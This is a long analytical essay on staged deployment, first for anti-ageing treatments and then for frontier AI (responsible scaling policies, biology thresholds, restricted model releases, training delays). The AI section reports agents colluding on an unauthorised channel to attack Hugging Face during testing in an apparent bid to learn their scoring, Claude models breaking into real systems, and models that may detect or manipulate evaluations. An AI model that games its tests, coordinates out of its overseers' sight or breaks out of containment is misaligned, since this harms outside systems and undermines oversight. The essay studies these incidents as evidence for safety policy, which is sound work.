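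Pensions show why this matters. Suppose people work from 20 to 65 and die at 85, so 45 years of work support 20 years of retirement. If they live to 105 and still retire at 65, the same 45 years have to support 40. Keeping the original balance would mean retiring at about 79. People could work that long only if they were still healthy in their 70s. Otherwise, taxes would have to rise or pensions fall.

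A funder who worries about inequality could also favour cheap treatments over expensive ones. A pill may cost a great deal to develop but very little to make, so its price can fall quickly once the patent expires. A therapy that specialists have to tailor to each patient may stay expensive for much longer. Davis compares life extension to television sets, which only the wealthy could afford at first, but the comparison fits pills much better than tailored therapies.

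The other protective measures are political. Legislators could set term limits and link retirement ages to life expectancy before anyone lives to 150. They have time, because someone who is 80 today can't turn 150 for another 70 years. But term limits would often remove the same legislators who have to vote for them. And when the French government raised the retirement age by two years in 2023, more than a million people marched against it. The example above would require raising it by 14 years.

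Effective altruists, who try to find where money and effort do the most good, have debated whether to support ageing research for the sake of the long-term future. Optimists think people who expect to live for centuries would take more care of the planet. They also think that if longer lives slowed technological change, there would be more time to deal with dangerous inventions. Sceptics reply that the first treatments would add only a few years, too few to change incentives much, but would slow the turnover of opinions immediately. Some participants think the question matters little if AI is likely to take over the important decisions within a few decades. Several agree that research on the social effects of life extension is neglected, and funding it seems sensible because the results would be useful to both sides.

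### The cost of waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If a treatment cut death rates by a tenth and everyone took it, about six million fewer people would die in the first year. That is roughly 100 times the earlier estimate for a gene drive that prevented a tenth of malaria deaths. This estimate is high, since no treatment reaches everyone at once and these deaths would still come later. But if treatment were delayed until society was ready, a very large number of people would die sooner, most of them already old or ill.

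The same daily toll appears in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as an argument for accepting considerable risk from AI. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would develop powerful treatments for ageing. People would then die at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds today and could expect to live about 1,400 more years, instead of the current average of about 40. If $x$ is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises average life expectancy when

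$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33% ($1 - 40/60$).

Launching at once may still be worse than waiting for safety research. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate before the launch and $m_1$ the rate afterwards, $p_0$ the risk of an immediate launch, and $r$ the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. Bostrom's simplest model then gives the best waiting time as

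$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or no wait at all if this is negative. The table applies the formula to a risk that falls by 10% a year. The last column supposes that an ordinary medical advance has already halved the death rate.

| Risk of launching now | Best wait at today's death rate | Best wait if the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 6.6 years |
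| 50% | 9.4 years | 15.3 years |

In this model, progress against ageing justifies waiting longer for AI, because fewer people die during the wait. This is probably the best case for differential development in the field, since a treatment for ageing would act as a protective technology by reducing the pressure to rush AI. Bostrom suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer superintelligence. The effect is smaller in his more detailed models, partly because he expects safety research to progress fastest soon after a capable system exists. His tentative advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to develop the capability quickly and then perhaps pause briefly before full use.

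The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, when extinction is a far greater loss to anyone who also cares about later generations. Bostrom's own earlier work emphasised this, including a 2003 paper showing that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom acknowledged that it left out other important factors and that his planned analysis of them "might never get done".

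Häggström's second objection is that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of universal death in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for people who value extra years less as they get more of them, and he says that the paper doesn't imply any particular policy. But he compares the gamble to risky surgery, and a patient who chooses surgery risks only one life. The average also doesn't reflect who benefits, because a launch certain to kill 97% of people would score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

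### Why ageing strains drug trials

New medicines already go through staged deployment. In Phase 1, researchers give a drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, they test it on up to a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In Phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then decides whether doctors may prescribe it, and the company keeps watching for rare side effects. The assumptions that failed for gene drives mostly hold for medicines, since patients can stop taking a pill and regulators can refuse the next step.

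Anti-ageing drugs are still hard to fit into the drug approval system. The FDA approves drugs for particular diseases or conditions and has never approved one for human ageing. The people who would take an anti-ageing drug are healthy, so they have more to lose than a cancer patient from the same side effect. They would also live for a long time, so a trial that measured survival would take many years.

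Suppose that 2% of the people in a trial die each year and that a drug cuts this by 10%. Half of them get the drug and half a placebo. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers need to observe this many deaths:

$$D = \frac{4(1.96+0.84)^2}{(\ln 0.9)^2} \approx 2{,}800$$

A trial to detect a 10% cut in deaths would have to follow some 30,000 people for five years. If the drug cut deaths by 20%, the trial would need to record only about 630 deaths, which would take a little over 7,000 people. A modest benefit is therefore very expensive to prove, although a 10% cut in deaths would be one of the larger achievements in medicine.

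Surrogate endpoints would avoid this expense, but they can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are linked to sudden death. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of 755 patients given one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. Ageing researchers have blood tests that estimate a person's biological age, but nobody has shown that a drug that improves the score makes people live longer.

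The proposed TAME trial (Targeting Aging with Metformin) is a compromise. It would give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, or a placebo to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. Researchers would count deaths and new cases of heart disease, cancer, dementia and similar illnesses. These illnesses matter to patients in themselves and are more common than death. If 6% of participants developed one of them or died each year, the trial would record about 860 such events, enough to detect a reduction of about 17% in their rate.

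The organisers discussed the design with the FDA in 2015, but ten years later they still hadn't raised all the money. Metformin's patent expired long ago, so no company could expect to recover the cost. The drug may also not work. A 2014 British study found that diabetics on metformin outlived similar people without diabetes, but a later Danish study found no such advantage. In a large American testing programme, metformin alone didn't significantly lengthen the lives of mice.

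### Testing on dogs first

Dogs get many of the same diseases as people and age several times faster. The company Loyal has enrolled 1,300 dogs aged ten or older at 70 veterinary clinics in a placebo-controlled trial of LOY-002, a daily pill meant to extend their healthy lives (Loyal, 2026). If 20% of these dogs died each year, the trial would record about 700 deaths in four years, enough to detect a 20% cut in the death rate. A human trial of the same size would need decades.

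Loyal may be able to sell the pill before the trial ends. Loyal's *What is FDA conditional approval* explains that, because the trial has to be large and long, the drug qualifies for a procedure meant for animal drugs that address an unmet need. The company must show that the drug is safe and has a reasonable expectation of working. It can then sell the drug for up to five years while it collects the rest of the evidence. If it can't produce that evidence, the approval lapses. This is an attractive form of staging because sales stop by default, so a regulator doesn't have to win an argument to withdraw the drug.

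In February 2025 the FDA accepted the evidence that LOY-002 might work, and in January 2026 it accepted the evidence on safety. Only the manufacturing standards remain. Loyal has been too optimistic about its timetable. In 2025 it hoped to finish the remaining requirements that year, but by January 2026 it expected to apply for approval in 2027.

An earlier decision shows how much can depend on a surrogate. In 2023 the FDA accepted that LOY-001, an injection for large dogs, had a reasonable expectation of extending their lives. Vet Candy's *What to know about anti-aging medication in development* (2023) reports that the evidence included a fall in IGF-1, a hormone that promotes growth, and improvements in how well the dogs functioned. Large dogs have more IGF-1 than small ones and die younger. But the hormone may do its harm while a puppy is growing, so lowering it in an adult could be too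 late. LOY-001 was due in 2026, but Loyal later gave 2027 for both it and a pill version, LOY-003. A November 2026 press release, *Argenta und Loyal geben Partnerschaft zur Weiterentwicklung von LOY-003 bekannt* ("Argenta and Loyal announce partnership to develop LOY-003 further"), still describes the pill as in early development.

### Reprogramming cells in the eye

The most ambitious human trial aims to make old cells young again. In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes could turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. Going that far in a living person would be too dangerous, because a cell that loses its specialised type can become a tumour. David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard left out the gene most closely tied to cancer and used the other three briefly, to make a cell younger without changing its type. Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, is testing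 this approach in the trial with a gene therapy called ER-100.

The FDA cleared the trial in January 2026 (Griffin, 2026, *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*). In June, *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) reported that the first participant had received the treatment. The first group has six patients. The therapy goes into an eye damaged by glaucoma. According to Huxiu, the company chose the eye because doctors can watch it closely and the treatment is unlikely to spread. The genes should work only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors have a way to switch them off.

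The staging is careful, but several scientists think the first stage came too soon. Matt Kaeberlein, who studies ageing at the University of Washington, saw great potential but also a high chance of catastrophic side effects. Others worried that the switch might not turn the genes off completely, and noted that the company had published no peer-reviewed results from monkeys. A disaster could also set back the whole field, including groups that had been more cautious.

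In October the company announced its first results, summarised in The Biotech Times' *Life Biosciences reports Phase 1 ER-100 data in glaucoma* (2026). Three patients had tolerated the lowest dose well, and tests of their field of vision showed some encouraging signs. Time's headline for Park (2026), *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*, was suitably cautious, since people often do better on these tests with practice. Three patients are also too few to rule out even a fairly common side effect.

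Even a complete success would provide little evidence about ageing in general. Life Biosciences treats one disease at a time and describes rejuvenation of the whole body as a distant goal. Choosing a disease gives the company an endpoint that the FDA recognises and results within months. The therapy stays in the eye, which makes the eye a good place to start but also means that doctors can't learn from it what the three genes would do in a liver or a brain.

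### Ways around the stages

People who don't want to wait for the trials can often legally bypass them. The simplest way is to ask a doctor for metformin or rapamycin, since doctors may prescribe an approved drug for purposes the regulator never assessed. The safety record of these drugs makes this less reckless, although most of that record comes from sick people. The main drawback is that researchers learn little, because thousands of people can take a drug for years without anyone comparing them with a similar group who didn't.

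Montana has gone further. A 2023 state law allowed people who aren't terminally ill to receive treatments that have passed only Phase 1, and a 2025 law created licences for clinics to sell them. Supporters see this as a matter of personal liberty, as Davis sees life extension itself. But passing Phase 1 means only that a few dozen people tolerated the drug. According to an industry analysis of trials from 2011 to 2020, only about 15% of drugs that pass Phase 1 later win US approval. Most treatments sold by these clinics would therefore probably turn out to be useless or too harmful. It is unclear how many clinics will open, because federal law still restricts the sale of unapproved drugs.

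Others travel abroad for treatment, as Elizabeth Parrish did when she went to Colombia in 2015 for her experimental gene therapy. In Próspera, a semi-autonomous business zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, the company Minicircle has charged about $25,000 for a gene therapy meant to build muscle and slow ageing. Honduras's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that such zones were unconstitutional, but Próspera kept operating. Small jurisdictions have a reason to compete for this business. A customer who falls ill later will usually be back home, where the clinic's regulator is unlikely to hear of it.

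Skipping stages has already hurt people. Around 2015, a Florida clinic charged patients with failing eyesight for injections of stem cells taken from their own fat. Three women lost most or all of their sight after the clinic treated both of their eyes on the same day. Even the smallest form of staged deployment, treating one eye and waiting a few weeks before treating the other, would have saved the sight in each woman's second eye.

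A dying patient has a better case for skipping the later trial phases than a healthy 45-year-old, who can wait for the results. For healthy customers, a state could at least require clinics to publish the outcomes for everyone they treat. This would expose a treatment that causes blindness, though it wouldn't replace a comparison group.

### Do untested drugs amount to an overhang?

Several drugs might slow ageing, but nobody has properly tested them for this in people. In the American testing programme, rapamycin and the diabetes drug acarbose both lengthened the lives of mice. If ten such drugs each had an independent 10% chance of working in people, the chance that at least one works would be 65% ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). The real chance is probably lower, since several candidates act on the same processes in cells and could fail together.

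This is a capability overhang only if some of the drugs work, and only trials can show that. It also couldn't cause the kind of jump that worries people about AI. After a good result, millions of people could start taking metformin within months, because factories already make it cheaply. Their death rates might fall soon, but the population would take decades to grow noticeably older, which leaves time to adjust pensions.

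This kind of overhang is mainly a missed benefit, and it persists in large part for lack of funding. The TAME trial of metformin would cost tens of millions of dollars. Loyal has raised more than $250 million to extend the lives of dogs because it can hope to sell a new drug. Investors can't expect a similar return from metformin, so a government or charity would have to pay for the trial.

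## How have these tools worked when AI developers adopted them?

AI developers have used these tools to make decisions such as who may use a model and when to start training the next one. But the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened during companies' own testing, before any stage of release. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which publishes long safety assessments of its Claude models and makes its money by selling them.

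### From containment levels to AI safety levels

In September 2023 Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It repeated the commitment in a later edition of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the containment levels of biology laboratories. It described dangerous capabilities in advance, tested new models for them, and moved to a higher level when a model crossed a threshold.

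Doubt about a model's risks could also trigger a higher safety level. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company released the model under the third level, ASL-3, because it couldn't rule out that the model would give substantial help to someone seeking a biological weapon. By contrast, in the American review of pandemic research that began in 2017, officials referred a project only if they "reasonably anticipated" a dangerous result, so an official who wasn't sure didn't have to refer it.

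ASL-3 includes classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, and protects the model's weights from theft.

The comparison with laboratories has limits. A biologist can look up the containment level for a known virus before ordering it, but Anthropic has to train a model to find out what it can do. NIH also wrote the rules for the laboratories it funded and could cut off their money. Anthropic writes its own levels, decides which of its models have reached them, and can change the policy.

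Anthropic (2026) substantially changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in a third version, released in February. In the July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to taking the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models.

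The new policy also relies less on levels. Anthropic says it can't specify far in advance which tests or safeguards it will need, so it recommends that developers make a strong argument that each system is safe. It admits that companies may disagree about what counts as a strong argument, and would prefer outside bodies to judge the arguments.

This reasoning is plausible, and Drexler made a similar argument about nanotechnology in 1986. But a company that just wanted more freedom could offer the same reasons. The change also weakened the most useful feature of a containment level, which is that somebody fixes the precautions before knowing how inconvenient they will be. For example, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels for models that could help develop new biological weapons. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at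 least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and to advise policymakers about the threats.

### Two thresholds for biology

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare specialists whom even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic suggests there may be only hundreds of these specialists in the world. Its concern is with weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

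In September 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. But Anthropic had made its judgement on Mythos 5.1 only three weeks earlier, and "with some uncertainty", according to the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its sister model.

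Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that it fell short of CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews these documents, quotes the main results. Participants used the model to write reports on two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which was released seven weeks earlier.

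However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overstated the originality of small variations on existing work. It apparently saved people a great deal of time, but the plans they produced with it probably wouldn't have worked. This is consistent with the laboratory trial of 153 novices, in which help with information did little for people who still had to do the laboratory work.

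Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is below CB-2 but criticizes the method. He says each new model does moderately better than the last, and Anthropic then decides whether the improvement is enough to matter, without having made clear what score would have crossed the threshold. He expects that someone will one day find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

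OpenAI ran into the same slow drip problem with GPT-2. If each new model is 15% more capable than the last on some scale, and reviewers consider anything under 20% a modest improvement, they will never see a large improvement, even though capability will double in five releases ($1.15^5 \approx 2.0$). Anthropic's definition of CB-2 offers some protection against this, because it compares what a team could do with the model with what it could do with the best models of 2023, a baseline that stays fixed as models improve. Reviewers lose this protection if they approve a model because it is much like the previous one.

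Test results can also become outdated. Some teams in the Mythos 5.2 exercise had serious trouble with the software around the model, which wasn't necessarily caused by the model itself. Better software could therefore raise the scores without any new training, so a single test before release only measures what people can do with the model at that time.

Repeating these tests is slow. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive evaluations. Automated tests are quicker, but it's harder to know whether a good score means that a person could carry out the plan. Meanwhile, Anthropic published new assessments on September 1, September 22 and November 9, whereas NIH had two and a half years of experience with its recombinant DNA rules before it first loosened them.

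### Releasing one model in two forms

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but an older model answered questions about certain risky topics. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of the safeguards removed. At first, only a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers could use it, through the Project Glasswing programme. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine could apply to use the unrestricted form of the November model.

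Anthropic can block a single question, whereas reviewers of biological research had to approve or stop whole projects. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic says that its safeguards were deliberately cautious and would sometimes catch harmless requests, but affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Even so, nearly all of the blocked requests may be harmless. Suppose that one session in 100,000 is dangerous, and that the safeguards catch it along with 5% of the others. They will interrupt about 5,000 harmless sessions for every dangerous one. This ratio is far worse than in the earlier example of research proposals, but each mistake does much less harm. A student who asks an innocent question about viruses gets an answer from a weaker model, while some tuberculosis researchers lost their funding for more than a year. A reviewer can accept many more false alarms when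 each one does little harm. They do more harm to a vaccine researcher whose whole job is on the restricted list, which is why the verification programmes matter.

This is mostly control over who gets access, and only partly staged deployment. The public and restricted forms came out on the same day, so the public release didn't depend on what happened in the restricted one. But Anthropic had given Project Glasswing an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, before it considered a model of that class safe for general use. In November the company went further and paused general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until its filters against misuse improve. That pause is closer to the European definition, since the next release depends on meeting a condition.

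Step-by-step release assumes that developers can halt the process, reverse it and learn from its early stages. AI models meet the first two assumptions better than gene drives do. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change the filters overnight or withdraw the model, so it can halt the release and reverse much of it, though it can't recall stolen weights. The third assumption is weaker. Vetted security companies are unlikely to try to make a biological weapon, so their good behaviour is poor evidence of what the public would do. The sterile mosquitoes that researchers released in Burkina Faso were similarly poor evidence of how a gene drive would behave, because their modification couldn't spread.

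### Harm during testing

Staged deployment rests on the assumption that little can go wrong before the first stage. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. During testing, the agents broke into Hugging Face, whose platform many developers use to share AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a contractor from the research group Redwood Research. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

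OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack lasting several days. METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. By working together, they could pursue goals that none could have achieved alone, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

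Isolating AI agents is much harder when there are many of them. If 1,200 agents each have an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70% ($1 - 0.999^{1200}$). If that agent can then tell the others how it got out, they don't need to find a way themselves. A laboratory leak is similar in that one escaped microbe can multiply, but it doesn't tell the microbes still inside how to escape.

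*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

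A restriction on customers couldn't have prevented any of this, because there were no customers yet. The bird flu experiments of 2011 are a closer comparison than a staged release, because evaluating a model, like those experiments, can create the danger it is meant to measure. Scientists had to make a virus that spread between mammals to learn whether it could, just as testers have to let a model try to break into a network to learn whether it can.

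Laboratory containment might therefore be most useful to AI developers for the tests themselves. Anthropic's policy had already identified AI systems inside AI companies as the most likely near-term source of sabotage by a model with the wrong goals. The break-ins were a different problem, and some remedies are ordinary, such as checking that a supposedly isolated computer has no internet connection. Another is to add a second barrier, as in the 1970s rules for recombinant DNA. In the Claude tests, telling a model that its targets were imaginary did not take the place of a second barrier.

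In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from badly aligned models as "low", up from "very low", because the disclosures of the incidents had made it less certain. It still released Mythos 5.1 and its sister model in September, with the restrictions already described.

### The six-week training delay

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest part of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. The company wanted at least six weeks to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. In the statement, quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

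Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, it would give up half its lead. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates from its modelling that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both views could be right, because a delay can weaken one company's position without much changing when the technology arrives.

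The delay probably has such a small effect because research continues during it. Researchers can find better methods and try them on smaller models, then use them all when the large run starts. Hardware overhang is almost irrelevant here, since even with a two-year doubling, six weeks of better chips add only about 4% ($2^{6/104} \approx 1.04$). Heninger's study found little sudden catch-up in other technologies, but we can't infer much about a long worldwide pause from a delay this short and partial. The two-to-three-day figure comes from a model, and nobody has yet seen what happens when training resumes.

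If the extra time produces much better security, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous systems arrive on the same day as before, since postponing danger was not its main purpose. One reader of the announcement asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader thought it was more than a delay, because the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Outsiders can't easily see what a company's chips are doing, whereas in 1974 they could see whether Berg's group had published a forbidden experiment. Evaluators with access to the company's internal records could check.

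#### Waiting before using a new model for research

Amodei also announced a less dramatic measure. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is an experiment, but the AI Futures Project expects it to have a larger effect than the training delay if Anthropic continues it while AI takes over more of the research. The median effect would be to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

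A two-week wait can have more effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every new frontier model. It also slows the process in which each model helps to build the next, which could make progress very fast. Amodei wants a law that would initially set such waits at 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of most white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

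The AI Futures Project supports longer waits but thinks they are far from enough. It wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He worries that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes that developers can make AI safe. The disagreement depends heavily on how much safety research remains to be done, which neither side knows for certain.

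#### OpenAI's other kind of overhang

OpenAI uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what models can do and what most people do with them. If companies stop training new models during such a delay but keep selling the old ones, users have time to find new uses for them, so this gap can shrink while hardware overhang grows.

OpenAI's remedy for its version of overhang is to get more people to use AI more fully. That helps an accountant who has been using a powerful model only to correct spelling. The remedy is less clearly good if the unused ability is dangerous, as with a model that fails a biology test only because its software is clumsy. In that case, a safety team needs to find the ability before other people do.

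### When safety and capability use the same models

Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious uses of AI. In Project Glasswing, an early example, defenders had by June 2026 used restricted models to secure important software before everyone else could use models that strong. The project applies differential development by controlling who gets a technology first. It is less decentralised than Buterin's proposed defensive acceleration because the AI developer chooses the defenders.

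It's harder to give safety research a similar lead inside an AI company, because the same model can help with both safety and capabilities research. Speeding up both equally doesn't change whether a dangerous capability or adequate protection against it arrives first. Suppose that, at today's pace, the capability is four years away and the protection is six. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies the speed of each kind of research.

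| Capability research | Safety research | Danger arrives | Protection arrives | Exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's speed | Today's speed | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| 2 times | 2 times | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year |
| 2 times | 1.5 times | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| 2 times | 3 times | Year 2 | Year 2 | None |

In this example, the protection arrives in time only if safety research speeds up at least 1.5 times as much as capability research. An equal speed-up halves the exposed period but also leaves people less time to react to what they learn.

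Some safety work also can't go much faster. If one of the six years of safety work goes to passing laws and running tests with human volunteers, doubling the speed of the other five brings protection in year 3.5 rather than year 3. MCNAIR's point about human labour also applies, since a developer might automate most of its programming and still need days of experts' time to judge whether a biological plan would work.

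In November 2026 METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three times. Mowshowitz, who reports this figure, objects to Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated research. One way to cross the threshold is for AI to double the overall rate of progress. Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double progress, which is true because experiments also need chips. But 1.9 is so close to two, and the range so wide, that a cautious company might have treated the result as Anthropic treated the uncertain biology tests for Opus 4. An overall figure also can't show whether safety or capability research is speeding up more.

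The 14-day wait is a better example of differential development than its name suggests, because it applies only to research on capabilities. Safety researchers could have two weeks with each new model before their colleagues start using it to build the next one. Two weeks is short, but the principle is sound, and a longer wait would give safety research a longer lead. However, somebody at the company would have to decide which projects count as safety. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, can reduce accidents and also make the product more attractive.

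### What is different about AI

The most obvious difference is that AI models are easier to copy than biological weapons. The staff at Stepnogorsk took years to reproduce an existing anthrax weapon, but someone who steals a model's weights needs only suitable chips and some ordinary engineering skill to run it as well as its owner could. Secrecy and security matter more for AI because a finished model already contains much of the practical skill that went into it.

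More money is also at stake. No biotechnology company lost sales in the 1974 moratorium, whereas Anthropic announced its training delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that attract talented people, but a company that gives up months of sales also needs its investors' support.

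An AI system may recognise that it is being tested, whereas a virus spreads between ferrets in the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, in which case good behaviour during an evaluation would be weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. In the Claude incidents, the models made nearly the opposite mistake by treating real systems as part of a simulation. Developers therefore have to worry that suspecting a test could make a model behave either better or worse than it otherwise would.

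#### The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such differences matter less than many people in AI safety believe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time for laws and institutions to adapt.

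They would also put most defences where the harm occurs. They prefer this to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because restrictions can fail suddenly and concentrate power. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can look for signs of fraud. In biology, the equivalent would be to rely more on DNA screening and air filters than on blocking questions about viruses.

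OpenAI complains that most people barely use what its models can do, and novices who had the best models of mid-2025 still couldn't finish their laboratory tasks. Both support the claim that adoption is slow. But slow adoption doesn't protect against what happens inside an AI company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, and METR's estimate of faster research concerns work by AI developers, who adopt their own models immediately.

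Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test computer with an unintended internet connection is a familiar security failure with known remedies. If so, better isolation should prevent most of these incidents. If more capable models keep getting around better isolation, the comparison with electricity will be harder to defend. Developers test new models every few weeks, so they should have much more evidence on this within a year.
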